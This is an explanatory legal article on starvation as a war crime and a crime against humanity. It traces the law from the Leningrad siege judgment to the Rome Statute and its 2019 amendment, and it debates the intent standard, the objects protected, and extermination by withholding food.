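# Deliberate starvation and deprivation of subsistence as international crimes

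## How starving civilians became an international crime

Deliberately starving civilians is a crime under international law. A commander who uses hunger as a weapon commits a war crime, and in some circumstances an official who starves people may commit a crime against humanity or genocide. The main legal text is the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) and defines the crimes it can try. No earlier treaty made starvation a crime, and as late as 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg held that an army could lawfully starve a besieged city into surrender.

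### States, individuals and kinds of crime

Most international law binds states, while international criminal law binds individuals. A state that breaks a treaty may have to stop, pay compensation, or answer before the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states and cannot imprison anyone. In an international criminal case, the defendant is a person, such as a minister, general or camp commandant, and the prosecutor must prove that person's conduct and state of mind. The same events can lead to both kinds of case. Kulamadayil (2024), in *Global Starvation Governance and International Law*, points out that allegations of starvation in Gaza figure both in genocide cases between states and in the ICC prosecutor's applications for arrest warrants. A judgment against a state does not establish any individual's guilt. Nor is an officer's rank enough for a conviction, since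 the Nuremberg judges of 1948 required "a personal dereliction" by the accused.

War crimes are serious violations of the rules of armed conflict, such as shooting prisoners. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, enslavement or extermination (mass killing, including by hunger) committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, in war or in peace. Genocide is killing, or certain other acts, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Starvation can be any of these crimes, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Can we prosecute starvation* (2018). The hard part is distinguishing deliberate starvation from lawful military action and from the other causes that usually contribute to a famine.

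### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires that the accused acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different mental requirement. Intent is broader here than in ordinary speech, because it covers both consequences a person means to cause and those the person is aware will occur in the ordinary course of events. Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

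Suppose a landlord cuts off the water to a block of flats. If he wants the tenants to go thirsty and move out, their thirst is his purpose. If he only wants the water for a swimming pool next door, but knows the tenants have no other supply, he acts with knowledge. He would be content if they found water elsewhere, but he knows they won't. A landlord is reckless if he digs beside the water main, hoping it will hold, after a plumber has warned him that it might burst.

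Article 30 covers purpose and knowledge. ICC judges have read it as excluding recklessness, because it requires awareness that a consequence will happen, not just that it may. D'Alessandra and Gillett, in *The War Crime of Starvation in Non-International Armed Conflict*, paraphrase the test as covering "foreseeable" consequences, which is looser than the statute because a consequence can be foreseeable even when no one expects it. The distinction matters for starvation because people who cause hunger often have another aim, such as a city's surrender. Lawyers still dispute whether knowledge is enough for the war crime of starvation.

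### What counts as famine

Hunger has its own technical scale. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which international agencies developed in Somalia in 2004, has five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency, and catastrophe or famine. In a crisis, households go short of food or manage only by using up what they need to earn a living. By the emergency phase they may be eating the seed for next year's planting, as Michigan Public's *A declaration of famine is rare* (2025) describes, and deaths are rising. "Catastrophe" describes a household with an extreme lack of food and no way left to cope. "Famine" describes an area, and the fact sheet from the IPC (2024) gives three thresholds for it:

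- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished;
- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition and disease together.

In a population of one million, the last threshold, two deaths per 10,000 people per day, means 200 deaths a day, or about 73,000 in a year if the rate holds. That is over 7% of the population, and roughly nine times the world's ordinary death rate. An area with the same population and 190 deaths a day would fall below the threshold while losing nearly 70,000 people a year.

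IPC analysts classify famines, but governments and international agencies declare them. The analysts can also classify a famine on "reasonable evidence" when they have clear evidence that an area has crossed two of the three thresholds and judge that it has probably crossed the third. By late 2024 the IPC had counted four famines in fifteen years: Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, and Sudan in 2024. The following year WFP (2025), the UN's food agency, reported confirmed famine in parts of the Gaza Strip and Sudan. The IPC scale measures how badly people are starving, whatever the cause, so a drought can produce the same numbers as a siege. A famine classification therefore does not prove a crime, and a prosecutor does not need one to bring a case.

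### A lawful weapon

Up to the Second World War, the laws of war let armies and navies starve an enemy, civilians included. The Lieber Code, which governed the Union army in the American Civil War, expressly allowed starvation where it would speed victory. Britain, the leading naval power, wanted to keep the same freedom at sea. In 1909 the House of Lords refused to ratify a declaration on naval war because it would have limited the navy's discretion to stop food shipments, according to the famine scholar Alex de Waal in the World Peace Foundation's *Operation Starvation, expanded version 2*. Britain then blockaded Germany in the First World War. De Waal puts German civilian deaths from hunger at about 750,000, though some historians give lower figures. The Allies continued the blockade for seven months after the armistice to make Germany sign the peace terms.

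In 1919, an Allied commission listed "deliberate starvation of civilians" among possible charges against the defeated powers. According to *Siege Starvation*, by the legal scholar Tom Dannenbaum, the charge lapsed when the plan for international trials collapsed.

In the Second World War Britain blockaded occupied Europe, and Churchill eased the blockade of Greece only under heavy pressure. The US air force named its mining of Japanese harbours Operation Starvation. Germany planned starvation on a much larger scale and for a different purpose. In a memorandum of May 1941, Herbert Backe, a senior official in the food ministry, accepted that millions would starve if Germany took what it needed from the Soviet Union. He gave no total, but de Waal reckons that his arithmetic implied 30 million. The occupiers did not starve that many people, but 1.3 million Soviet prisoners of war died of hunger,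 disease and exposure within four months of the invasion.

Accounts differ on how the Nuremberg judges dealt with the starvation of prisoners of war. De Waal writes that no one faced charges there for starving them. Dannenbaum, citing the judgment, says the main tribunal convicted senior Nazis for starving prisoners of war, occupied populations and slave labourers. Much of the difference is about labels, because the Nuremberg Charter contained no separate crime of starvation and the tribunal dealt with it as part of wider crimes such as extermination and persecution. All these victims were already in German hands, unlike the people of Leningrad, who were on the other side of the front.

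### Leningrad and the High Command case

By September 1941 German troops had surrounded Leningrad on three sides, and Hitler decided to let the city starve rather than accept the casualties of storming it, as Deutschlandmuseum's *The Leningrad Blockade Badge* explains. Over a million people died. After the war, an American tribunal tried Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb, who had commanded the German forces at Leningrad, and thirteen other senior officers in the High Command case.

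The charge over the siege depended on an order to fire on civilians trying to escape. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949), German artillery was to fire on them as far from the lines as possible, so that the infantry would not have to shoot them at close range. The judges found that von Leeb knew of the order and approved it. To decide whether it was lawful, they quoted a treatise by the American lawyer Charles Cheney Hyde. Hyde wrote that a commander may cut off every outside source of food to a besieged place and, if the defenders expel civilians to save provisions, may drive them back in to hasten the surrender. The judges wrote that "we might wish the law were otherwise" but found that the order was not criminal.

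The tribunal's printed judgment cites Hyde, although de Waal says it cites the Lieber Code. Hyde's sentence about driving civilians back repeats the Code almost word for word, so the 1863 rule did reach Nuremberg indirectly. It fit the case poorly because Hyde wrote about civilians whom the defending commander had expelled, while the German order concerned people who might flee on their own. The judges did not explain why the same rule should apply to both. They convicted von Leeb only over a different order, on the treatment of Soviet civilians, and sentenced him to time served.

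### The limits of 1949

In 1949, 64 states met in Geneva to revise the humanitarian treaties. The Fourth Geneva Convention, on civilians, gave occupying powers a duty to keep the population fed. It did much less outside occupied territory. Article 23 required states to let through medical supplies for all civilians, but food only for children under fifteen, expectant mothers and maternity cases. These duties did not apply if the blockading state had serious reasons to fear that the goods would be diverted, that controls would fail, or that the enemy's war effort or economy would gain "a definite advantage".

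The last exception could apply to a shipment of powdered milk for infants in a besieged city, because the shipment might free the city's own milk for the garrison. Flour for the adults was not protected at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes these treaties, conceded in its 2025 commentary that a broad reading of the exception would let a state block virtually anything, as Just Security's *Significantly Diminished* reports. For sieges, the Convention asked the parties only to "endeavour" to agree on evacuating the wounded, the sick, the old, children and maternity cases. The drafters also left these rules off the list of "grave breaches", the violations that states must prosecute. Article 23 was still the first rule to oblige a besieger to let some food through, though nothing in the Convention forbade starving the people it did not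 cover.

The powers that relied on blockade had several reasons to oppose a ban. The historians Nicholas Mulder and Boyd van Dijk, quoted in Al Jazeera's *Starvation is a war crime. So why is it so rarely prosecuted?* (2025), attribute blockade's appeal for Britain and France to "low public visibility and high pay-off". A blockade kills slowly and at a distance, often through disease, and the blockading power can blame the enemy's rationing. A ban would also have cast doubt on what the Allies had just done. *Preparing for War* (van Dijk, 2022) shows that American and British drafters wanted a free hand in future operations. The colonial powers were also already fighting insurgencies. The Soviet Union opposed the Western powers on much else, but it agreed with them on blockade and starvation, according to Just Security's *Review of Preparing for War*. Each expected another world war and did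 not want to give up a weapon that the others might keep.

The case for siege was humanitarian as well as self-interested. Its defenders argue that encirclement can spare both sides a bloody assault, and that its slowness leaves time to avoid civilian deaths. Dannenbaum thinks the slowness makes siege worse, because hunger wears down people's ability to keep their political loyalties and even to put those they love before food. Dannenbaum compares this to torture. If the comparison holds, military usefulness can't excuse starvation any more than it can excuse torture.

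### From ban to crime, 1977 to 1998

The ban came in 1977, in two treaties that supplement the Geneva Conventions. Additional Protocol I covers wars between states and Additional Protocol II covers civil wars. Both prohibit starving civilians as a method of fighting, and both protect objects indispensable to survival, such as crops, livestock, drinking water and irrigation works. Protocol I still lets an army destroy food that only enemy troops use. D'Alessandra and Gillett recount that the civil-war article was nearly dropped from the draft, at a time when many governments hesitated to accept any rules for internal conflicts. The conference eventually adopted it by consensus.

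The change undercut the reasoning of 1948. The ICRC argues in *IHL and the challenge of maintaining food security in armed conflict* (2024) that a besieger can no longer justify deliberate mass starvation of civilians by claiming to aim only at the fighters among them. In 2005 a claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia held that the protection of indispensable objects had become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

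Little had changed for individuals, though, because Protocol I did not list starvation as a grave breach. A state that starved a city broke the law, but there was no international crime called starvation with which to charge its generals.

The Rome conference of 1998 made the intentional starvation of civilians as a method of warfare a war crime. Governments were still reluctant to go further. De Waal notes that the conference rejected a Cuban proposal to prohibit blockade, at a time when the United States and its allies were enforcing sanctions on Iraq. The new crime also applied only to wars between states. A parallel provision for civil wars dropped out late in the drafting, and nobody has fully explained why. Dannenbaum finds administrative oversight the most convincing explanation. Charles Garraway, who was at the conference, believed the provision narrowly failed to win over reluctant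 governments. A Swiss official who later searched the records found no real answer. The World Peace Foundation observed that every famine situation in 2018 was in a type of conflict the crime did not cover. In 2019, ICC member states adopted an amendment extending the crime to civil wars, but it binds only the states that ratify it.

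## The war crime of starving civilians

Article 8(2)(b)(xxv) of the Rome Statute defines the crime as "intentionally using starvation of civilians as a method of warfare". The perpetrator must do this by depriving civilians of objects indispensable to their survival, which includes deliberately blocking relief supplies. No international court has yet given judgment on the crime, so lawyers argue about its meaning from the text, the drafting record and the older rules of war behind it.

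The Elements of Crimes, the document in which ICC member states list what a prosecutor must prove for each offence, break the crime into four parts. In Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(xxv) Starvation as a method of warfare*, an entry in an online legal digest, they come to this:

- the conduct happened during an international armed conflict and had a connection with it;
- the accused knew the facts that made the situation an armed conflict;
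- the accused deprived civilians of objects indispensable to their survival;
- the accused intended to starve civilians as a method of warfare.

The deprivation requires only that the accused knew civilians would lose objects indispensable to their survival. Case Matrix Network lists the intent to starve separately, as a "specific" mental element. Most of the argument over sieges is about this intent.

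### The conflict and its victims

The accused need not know whether the war is legally classed as international or civil. D'Alessandra and Gillett point out that even ICC judges have disagreed on this, with two panels classifying the same fighting differently in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga.

The required connection with the conflict narrows the crime more. A government that starves people during a war in the same country does not commit a war crime if the hunger has nothing to do with the fighting. In 2019, a UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar concluded that most of the restrictions on movement, food and relief it had documented were not directly connected with the country's armed conflict. Dannenbaum cites that finding, along with the shortages in North Korea and Venezuela, to show how much contemporary mass hunger falls outside the war crime.

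The victims must be civilians, but they need not belong to the enemy side. In a standard commentary on the Rome Statute, which D'Alessandra and Gillett follow closely, Michael Cottier and Emilia Richard include a party's own civilians on its own territory among the possible victims. A government that burns the granaries of its own villages to weaken an enemy could therefore commit the crime.

### What counts as deprivation

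Burning crops, poisoning wells and turning back aid lorries are clear cases of deprivation, but omissions are harder to classify. An occupying army has a legal duty to keep the population supplied, and Cottier and Richard raise the possibility that failing in such a duty is a deprivation. D'Alessandra and Gillett would apply the same reasoning to an armed group that controls territory and could let supplies through but chooses not to.

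Nobody has settled how long a deprivation must last, which matters when an army cuts a city's water for two days and then restores it. Lawyers also disagree about whether goods are indispensable when substitutes are available. If a blockading navy stops one cargo of grain and the population has plenty from elsewhere, some argue that the cargo was never indispensable. Others argue that if people needed it on the day the navy stopped it, a later delivery doesn't undo the deprivation.

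The statute uses "wilfully" in the phrase about relief supplies and "intentionally" elsewhere. This makes the required mental state unclear, because "wilfully" can include recklessness in other parts of the law of war. D'Alessandra and Gillett doubt that the drafters meant to lower the standard, and suggest that the word may simply excuse an army whose fighting happens to close the road a convoy was using.

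### Food, medicine and electricity

The list of protected objects comes from Article 54 of Additional Protocol I. The article uses "such as" to introduce its examples, which range from foodstuffs to irrigation works, so other objects can qualify. Clothing and shelter, for example, can be indispensable to survival in a hard winter.

There is a good case that the crime covers depriving civilians of medicine. The ICRC-sponsored commentary on the 1977 treaties uses a 1973 English dictionary to define starvation narrowly, as hunger. But the negotiators who wrote the Elements of Crimes took a wider view. They noticed that the equivalent word in most of their languages also covers being deprived of other necessities, according to *The Crime of Starvation and Methods of Prosecution and Accountability*, a 2019 paper from Global Rights Compliance, a legal advisory firm in The Hague. Medicine and blankets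 came up as examples. The World Peace Foundation's *Reframing Medical Deprivation Within the Starvation War Crime Paradigm* reports that a working draft included a footnote stating this wider meaning. One delegation had minor reservations, and the majority dropped the footnote because they thought the words "objects indispensable to their survival" already covered the point.

Global Rights Compliance also argues that the meaning of "starve" has to match the list of protected objects. If those objects include medicine but "starve" refers only to food, a prosecutor would have to prove that someone who destroyed a town's medicine did so to deprive it of food. Since the list is open-ended, it makes more sense to broaden the meaning of "starve" than to shorten the list.

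The word "objects" still excludes services such as surgery and ambulance transport. The World Peace Foundation piece addresses this by looking at what medical services consume, such as insulin, oxygen, blood and generator fuel. Besieged people have eaten grass and melted snow for water, but they cannot improvise a substitute for insulin. Shelling a hospital would count as starvation only if the prosecutor showed that the population's survival depended on what the attack destroyed and that the attacker had the intent to starve. Otherwise, the separate rules that protect hospitals apply.

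The text covers fuel and electricity less clearly. Cottier and Richard accept power sources "under certain circumstances", and the judges who issued the ICC's Gaza warrants in 2024 treated fuel and electricity as part of the deprivation. The best argument for including them is that water and heating can depend on them. In *Applying a Systems Lens to Starvation as a Method of Warfare*, Yousuf Syed Khan, a lawyer who has worked on several UN inquiries, describes the siege of Mariupol in 2022. Within a week, Russian-aligned forces had destroyed all fifteen electricity inputs to the city. The water and heating systems relied on electric pumps, and temperatures fell to −12°C. People drank water from their radiators. Article 54 already protects irrigation works, which provide food only indirectly, so protecting a pumping station's power supply would be a small extension.

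Applying the crime to bank closures would extend it much further. During the war in Tigray, the Ethiopian government froze accounts, suspended salaries and forced more than 600 bank branches to close. Some markets still had food, but people could not get at the money to buy it. Khan concedes that the crime as drafted does not expressly cover such administrative and economic systems. A prosecutor would have to argue that closing the banks was the means of depriving people of food, and no court has ruled on that argument. D'Alessandra and Gillett leave open a similar question about goods that people sell for a living, such as cash crops.

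### Why no one has to die

When states were negotiating the Elements of Crimes in 1999, the United States proposed an additional element requiring that at least one person had died of starvation as a result of the deprivation. The other delegations did not accept it. A prosecutor must prove the deprivation and the intent, but not that anyone died or fell ill.

Requiring proof of death would make the crime harder to prosecute, partly because causation is difficult to establish. Most people who die in a famine die of infections that hunger and bad water have made lethal, and the besieged authorities' own rationing decisions may have contributed. In 1994, a UN commission of experts reported that supplies had been extremely limited during the siege of Sarajevo. It found no sign that anyone had died of starvation, cold or dehydration, and for that reason thought it unlikely that anyone could be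 liable. Under the Rome Statute, the lack of deaths would not by itself rule out liability.

Dannenbaum adds that a conviction for starvation alone can understate what happened. If a siege kills thousands, the judgment should also record the killing, and a prosecutor can charge other crimes, such as extermination, for the same acts.

### Article 54 and "whatever the motive"

Article 54 is also the best guide to the intent requirement, because the statute places the crime within the established framework of the law of war. Article 54(2) forbids attacking, destroying, removing or disabling indispensable objects for the specific purpose of denying their sustenance value to civilians or to the enemy, "whatever the motive", including starving people out or making them move away.

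The second paragraph of the article applies when an attacker's purpose is to deny food, whatever his motive. A captain who burns a wheat field so that nobody can eat the wheat has that purpose, whether he wants the villagers dead, gone, or merely unable to feed guerrillas. If he burns the field because snipers are hiding in it, he is not attacking the wheat as food, and the paragraph does not apply. Similarly, an army may shell an irrigation channel that enemy troops are using as a trench, but may not breach it to ruin the harvest.

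The third paragraph makes exceptions for food that only the enemy's forces use, and for objects that directly support military action. But an army may never act against those objects if it can expect to leave civilians so short of food or water that they starve or have to move. Another exception allows a state to destroy supplies on its own territory to slow an invader, when imperative military necessity requires it. Additional Protocol II, on civil wars, has no equivalent. D'Alessandra and Gillett note that this is one of the few points on which civilians have more protection in a civil war than in an international one.

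Two features of Article 54 limit its use in a criminal trial. First, the Rome Statute does not repeat the words "whatever the motive", so judges can use them only to interpret the crime. Second, the verbs in the second paragraph ("attack, destroy, remove or render useless") cover burning a field more clearly than stopping a food lorry at a checkpoint, and defenders of siege warfare rely on that difference.

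### Civil wars and the 2019 amendment

The 2019 amendment, Article 8(2)(e)(xix), makes the same conduct a crime in civil wars. Its text repeats the 1998 wording except for a phrase tying relief supplies to the Geneva Conventions. According to *Switzerland Proposes the War Crime of Starvation in NIAC* (non-international armed conflict), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, this difference is not substantive.

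The drafts that went to Rome had covered both international and civil wars, in 1997 and again in January 1998. Dannenbaum favours an oversight as the explanation for the omission of civil wars, largely because the clause sat in the draft next to provisions on disproportionate force that had no basis in the civil-war treaty. A political trade seems likelier, because the testimony for it is more direct. Hermann von Hebel, who chaired the conference's working group on war crimes, wrote with Darryl Robinson the next year that the crime had caused considerable controversy even for international wars, and that including it for internal ones "appeared impossible". Delegates whom D’Alessandra and Gillett consulted agreed, and the two suspect that negotiators gave up the clause to preserve a fragile compromise on civil wars. Cottier and Richard dispute that the crime was controversial for international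 wars, so the accounts conflict, but von Hebel ran the negotiations and wrote soon after them.

The omission took two decades to correct. In 2009, Belgium proposed several additions to the list of war crimes, but starvation was not one of them, and diplomats spent most of their time on the long negotiation over the crime of aggression.

The amendment takes effect for each ICC member a year after that member ratifies it. If a member has not ratified, the court cannot try its nationals for starving civilians in a civil war, or anyone for doing so on its territory. Dannenbaum gave Nigeria and Mali as examples in 2022. Both belong to the ICC and had civil wars with allegations of starvation, but the court could not hear a starvation charge in either. According to the Opinio Juris post, the amendment was likely to matter most if the Security Council referred a civil war to the court. National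 courts may matter sooner, since Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands, South Korea and other states punish starvation in civil wars under their own law.

### A siege with fighters and civilians inside

Suppose an army surrounds an enemy town that holds 40,000 civilians and 2,000 fighters and has enough food for thirty days. The commander stops every lorry. He also turns back aid convoys, because he can't control who eats the food once it is inside. In his written orders, he names the garrison as the target and expresses regret for the townspeople, and he keeps one road open for any who want to leave.

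The commander's staff then report that the garrison has seized the food stores. If the garrison keeps a year's supply for itself, 730,000 rations, the civilians will have 530,000, enough for about thirteen days. The commander reads the report and continues the siege.

Some lawyers think a commander commits the war crime of starvation only if he uses the civilians' suffering as a weapon. Under this interpretation, the purpose reading, the prosecutor would have to prove that the commander wanted the townspeople to go hungry because their hunger would help him win. An order predicting that desperate families would force the garrison to surrender would be good evidence, and so would mines on the exit road. On the facts given, he would probably be acquitted, because the civilians' hunger would count as incidental harm, like the deaths of people living beside a munitions factory when it is attacked.

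Other lawyers favour the knowledge reading, under which the prosecutor need only prove that the commander deliberately cut off the food and knew that civilians would starve as a result. ICC judges have described the required awareness as "virtual certainty". The staff report comes close to proving that he had it, and his regret is no defence. He could have a defence if he honestly expected the town to surrender within a week, because he would not have been virtually certain on the first day that anyone would starve, and recklessness is not enough. This defence becomes weaker as he reads more reports.

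The wording can support either requiring a purpose to starve civilians or requiring only knowledge that they will starve. "Intentionally", "using" and "method" all suggest a person who employs starvation as a tool, and the Elements require an intent to starve as well as the deprivation itself. But the law of war has no settled definition of "method of warfare", which may mean no more than conduct that forms part of the hostilities. Article 30, the statute's general rule on intent, treats a person who is aware that a consequence will follow as intending it. Article 54 of Additional Protocol I forbids destroying food to deny it to the enemy as well as to civilians, so a commander who burned a town's crops would not be excused because he was targeting the garrison. It would be odd if he could lawfully achieve the same result by blocking food deliveries.

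Dannenbaum also argues that this commander would be guilty even if the crime requires purpose. A town with 2,000 fighters in it is still a civilian population. The commander can starve the garrison only by depriving the whole town, so he aims to deprive civilians as a means to another end. ICC judges have reasoned similarly about gunfire, treating an attack on "civilians and fighters alike" as aimed at both. The argument works only if the crime requires intent to deprive civilians, rather than intent to make them suffer. The Elements use the word "starve", which can be read either way.

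The purpose reading would exclude most sieges from the crime, while the knowledge reading would include almost any siege that cuts a mostly civilian population off from food. Other rules provide little protection against the sieges that the purpose reading excludes. The rule against disproportionate harm applies to "attacks", and some lawyers deny that a siege is one. Even if it is, the statute punishes only clearly disproportionate attacks, and only in international wars.

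The required state of mind is harder to prove when a besieger cuts off power instead of food. Khan proposes four conditions for inferring it. The population's access to food, water or medicine must depend on the system that the besieger disabled. There must be no realistic alternative at the scale people need. The loss must push them below what they need to survive, for which he suggests benchmarks such as 15 litres of water per person per day. Finally, the accused must actually have known of the dependence and the lack of alternatives. A planning document can prove this knowledge. Khan cites a 2008 paper in which Israeli officials calculated how food supplies to Gaza related to nutrition there as evidence that an institution understood the system it controlled. Meeting all four conditions would support a finding of knowledge and provide some evidence of purpose, though a court could still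 want more.

### Necessity, slowness and torture

Lawyers who want the crime to stay narrow are mostly concerned with what an army is supposed to do instead of laying siege. Françoise Hampson, a specialist in the law of war, reports the usual estimate that storming a town takes three to five attackers for every defender, while a siege takes about one. Yoram Dinstein, who wrote a leading textbook, calls the Article 54 ban "untenable in practice" because armies have found no other way to take a defended town. Hampson worries that if the rules make siege impossible, armies will ignore them.

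The second half of their case is that starvation is slow. Unlike a bomb, which kills at once, a siege begins while civilians still have food, and supplies run down over weeks. At any point the garrison can surrender or the civilians can leave. A commander can sincerely hope to win before anyone starves, and a siege may even look merciful compared with street fighting.

Dannenbaum disputes much of this on its own terms. Sieges rarely succeed through the threat of hunger alone, since defenders give in to deprivation as it worsens. Judging each day's decision separately hides the total harm, because one more day seems a small addition. Civilians have no duty to leave their homes and do not lose their protection by staying. An army can also confine a garrison by surrounding the town and keeping weapons out while letting food in. As for necessity, the law of war already forbids many militarily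 useful acts; for example, a patrol behind enemy lines may not shoot its prisoners, even if taking them along would wreck its mission.

His main reply, the comparison with torture, draws on two philosophers. Henry Shue argued in 1978 that torture differs from killing in battle because its victim is already defenceless and can escape only by betraying something they care about. David Sussman later argued that the wrong lies in what pain does to the victim's will, because the torturer uses the victim's own body against them. Someone who is only threatened can weigh the threat and decide, but someone in severe pain cannot step back from the bodily urge to make it stop.

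In Dannenbaum's account, hunger in a besieged town does both political and social damage. The need to eat weakens people's resolve to hold out, and the besieger is usually counting on this. Hunger also makes it harder for parents, neighbours and friends to put one another first, whether or not the besieger cares. During a famine in the 1940s in what is now Malawi, many men abandoned their wives and children. Both kinds of damage take time. Months of hunger may take away a person's ability to choose, which a quick threat of death leaves intact, so the slowness that defenders of siege warfare offer as an excuse is how the harm is done.

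This is a good answer to the claim that a siege is mild because it is slow, but it has weaker points. A torturer controls one person's body in detail and can stop the pain at will, whereas a besieger controls only what enters the town. Dannenbaum admits this and calls siege starvation a "societal analogue" of torture rather than torture itself. But the absolute ban on torture may rest partly on the torturer's personal control, in which case it would not fully extend to siege starvation.

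The evidence about how starving people behave is also more mixed than the theory might suggest. A UN inquiry on North Korea reported that mothers had ruined their health by skipping meals for their families, and de Waal warns against supposing that hunger reduces people to animals. Dannenbaum replies that self-sacrifice fits the theory too, because people feel the conflict only because their commitments survive. The same is true of torture victims, many of whom never talk. But the social half of the theory is hard to test if both selfishness and generosity count as confirmation.

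A commander who hopes only that the garrison's own food will run out isn't trying to break the civilians' will. Dannenbaum responds that soldiers will not be the first to starve. In the town above, the garrison would still have almost a year's food when the civilians ran out, so the commander must be prepared either to starve 40,000 people to get at the 2,000 in the garrison, or to rely on the townspeople's desperation to end the siege sooner. His argument seems right wherever the fighters control the food stores. If everyone shares the food equally, the fighters weaken as fast as the civilians, and the commander's claim that he is only after the garrison becomes more believable.

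The theory also fits the beginning of a siege poorly. The crime does not require that anyone suffer, so a commander could commit it while every household still has flour. Dannenbaum says that courts can presume the harm once the deprivation begins, much as they presume severe suffering when rape is charged as torture. That presumption is more reliable in the sixth week of a siege than in the first. A short siege that ended before food ran out would be hard to describe as torture, and Dannenbaum's case against it would have to rest on the ordinary rule against endangering civilians. For long sieges, which are the ones that produce famine, the comparison with torture gives judges a moral reason to prefer the knowledge reading, though Dannenbaum does not claim that it settles what the text means.

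### Mismanagement and the allocation of resources

The words "method of warfare" also distinguish the crime from bad government. Cottier and Richard say the deprivation must be aimed at a military advantage or some other objective against an adversary, and they read the intent requirement as excluding starvation that results from "unintended mismanagement". On their reading, a finance minister who mishandles a wartime grain purchase commits no war crime, and neither does a government that allocates food, land or water harmfully for reasons unconnected with an enemy.

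The exclusion does not protect every failure to act. A deliberate decision not to supply a population can become what Cottier and Richard call a method of combat "by default" if it is directed against an adversary. The exclusion would also be less secure if judges adopted a looser definition of "method of warfare". In the ICRC-sponsored commentary, using starvation as a method means deliberately provoking it, and Khan points out that any further motive would then not matter. The prosecutor would still have to prove intent and a connection with the war.

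Suppose that during a war, a ministry diverts a river to cotton farms because cotton earns foreign currency, knowing that the villages downstream will run out of water. The diversion is deliberate but not aimed at an adversary, so under Cottier and Richard's test the officials have not used starvation as a method of warfare. They may have done so if they chose that river because the villages shelter rebels.

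## Extermination by withholding food and medicine

Officials who divert a river to cotton farms and leave the villages downstream without water may be guilty of a crime against humanity, because such crimes do not require a war or an enemy. If many villagers die, the obvious charge is extermination, whose definition in the Rome Statute mentions depriving people of food.

More than 294 million people were at the IPC's crisis phase or worse in 2024, most of them outside armed conflict, according to *Starvation as a Crime Against Humanity* (2025), a proposal from a study group of the American Branch of the International Law Association (ABILA). Much of the hunger outside armed conflict does not result from a crime, but governments have also starved people in peacetime.

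Judges have examined extermination by hunger most fully in cases about the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979. They upheld convictions for deaths from hunger and exhaustion, but mostly as murder rather than extermination.

### The definition

Article 7(1)(b) of the Rome Statute lists extermination, and Article 7(2)(b) defines it to include "the intentional infliction of conditions of life", such as "the deprivation of access to food and medicine". The conditions must be "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population".

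The words "inter alia" (among other things) come before the example of food and medicine, so depriving people of water or of shelter in winter could also count. The text names medicine, which avoids the argument lawyers have had about medicine under the war crime of starvation. The word "access" also helps a prosecutor, because a government can cut people off from food without destroying any, by locking a warehouse, cancelling ration cards or forbidding travel to the next district.

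The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* set out four things to prove:

- the accused killed at least one person, which can be by inflicting such conditions of life;
- the conduct was a mass killing of civilians, or part of one;
- it was part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population;
- the accused knew this, or intended it.

"Killed" means the same as "caused death", and the footnotes allow for indirect methods of killing. An official whose order leads to a single death can therefore be guilty of extermination if that death is part of a mass killing that others are also carrying out. The first deaths in a mass killing count as part of it.

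Extermination requires a death, unlike the war crime of starvation or genocide by inflicting conditions of life calculated to destroy a group. Genocide, however, requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The victims of extermination don't have to belong to such a group. They can be the old, the residents of one district, or people with nothing in common except the ration list they were on.

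Mass killing has no fixed minimum number of deaths. International judges have accepted fewer than sixty as enough, and Simone Luciano's *Starvation at the International Criminal Court* cites a Rwandan case with sixteen. Judges look at when and where people died, how the killers chose them, and whether they targeted a group or particular individuals.

Famine deaths raise a further problem because they are scattered over many places and months. Some judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal were willing to add up separate incidents to reach the required scale. Appeal judges at the Rwanda tribunal refused to combine killings by different perpetrators in different prefectures over two months, and said the events must form one and the same crime. A prosecutor could try to meet this stricter test by tracing the deaths to one national ration order, but that would be much harder if each district had its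 own shortages and officials.

### An attack without soldiers

Every crime against humanity requires an attack on a civilian population, which the Elements define as a course of conduct in which people repeatedly commit the acts listed in Article 7. Those acts "need not constitute a military attack". Confiscating food across a province can qualify if the confiscations amount to one of the listed crimes, such as murder, extermination, persecution or "other inhumane acts" that intentionally cause great suffering.

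That proviso means a prosecutor cannot always prove the attack before addressing the officials' state of mind. If hunger is the only harm, it can be an attack only if some of those responsible inflicted it with a criminal state of mind. If the authorities are also shooting, deporting or enslaving people, the attack is easier to prove, and the hunger can form part of it.

The attack must be widespread or systematic, but need not be both. According to the Rwanda tribunal's rulings, which Luciano collects, a widespread attack is massive, frequent and large in scale, while a systematic one follows a regular pattern under a common policy and uses substantial resources. A national system of grain quotas that police enforce in every village would normally be both. The victims can be "any" civilian population, including the government's own citizens.

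The attack must also have a policy behind it, which means that a state or organization has to "actively promote or encourage" the attack. ICC judges have said that the policy need not come from the top of the government, and have accepted that an organization can be a group that governs territory or any body capable of carrying out such an attack.

In *Tom Dannenbaum on international criminal law and starvation*, a talk to a conference on famine, Dannenbaum said that famine atrocities will "almost always" meet these requirements. This is convincing for starvation that depends on checkpoints and search squads, but less convincing when officials take food or water for some other purpose and let people go without. The policy must be to attack civilians, and a policy of exporting rice is not, on its face, a policy of attacking the farmers who grew it. The prosecutor would have to show that depriving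 the farmers had become part of what the government was promoting.

A footnote to the Elements accepts that a government can also pursue a policy by deliberately failing to act, but only "in exceptional circumstances" and if the failure is "consciously aimed at encouraging such attack". Judges may not infer the policy "solely from the absence of governmental or organizational action".

After a harvest fails, a government with grain in its warehouses might send none to one province. Evidence that the grain never arrived would not by itself prove a policy, because the cause could be a fuel shortage or incompetence. Minutes in which ministers agree to withhold the grain until the province stops voting for the opposition would be much stronger evidence.

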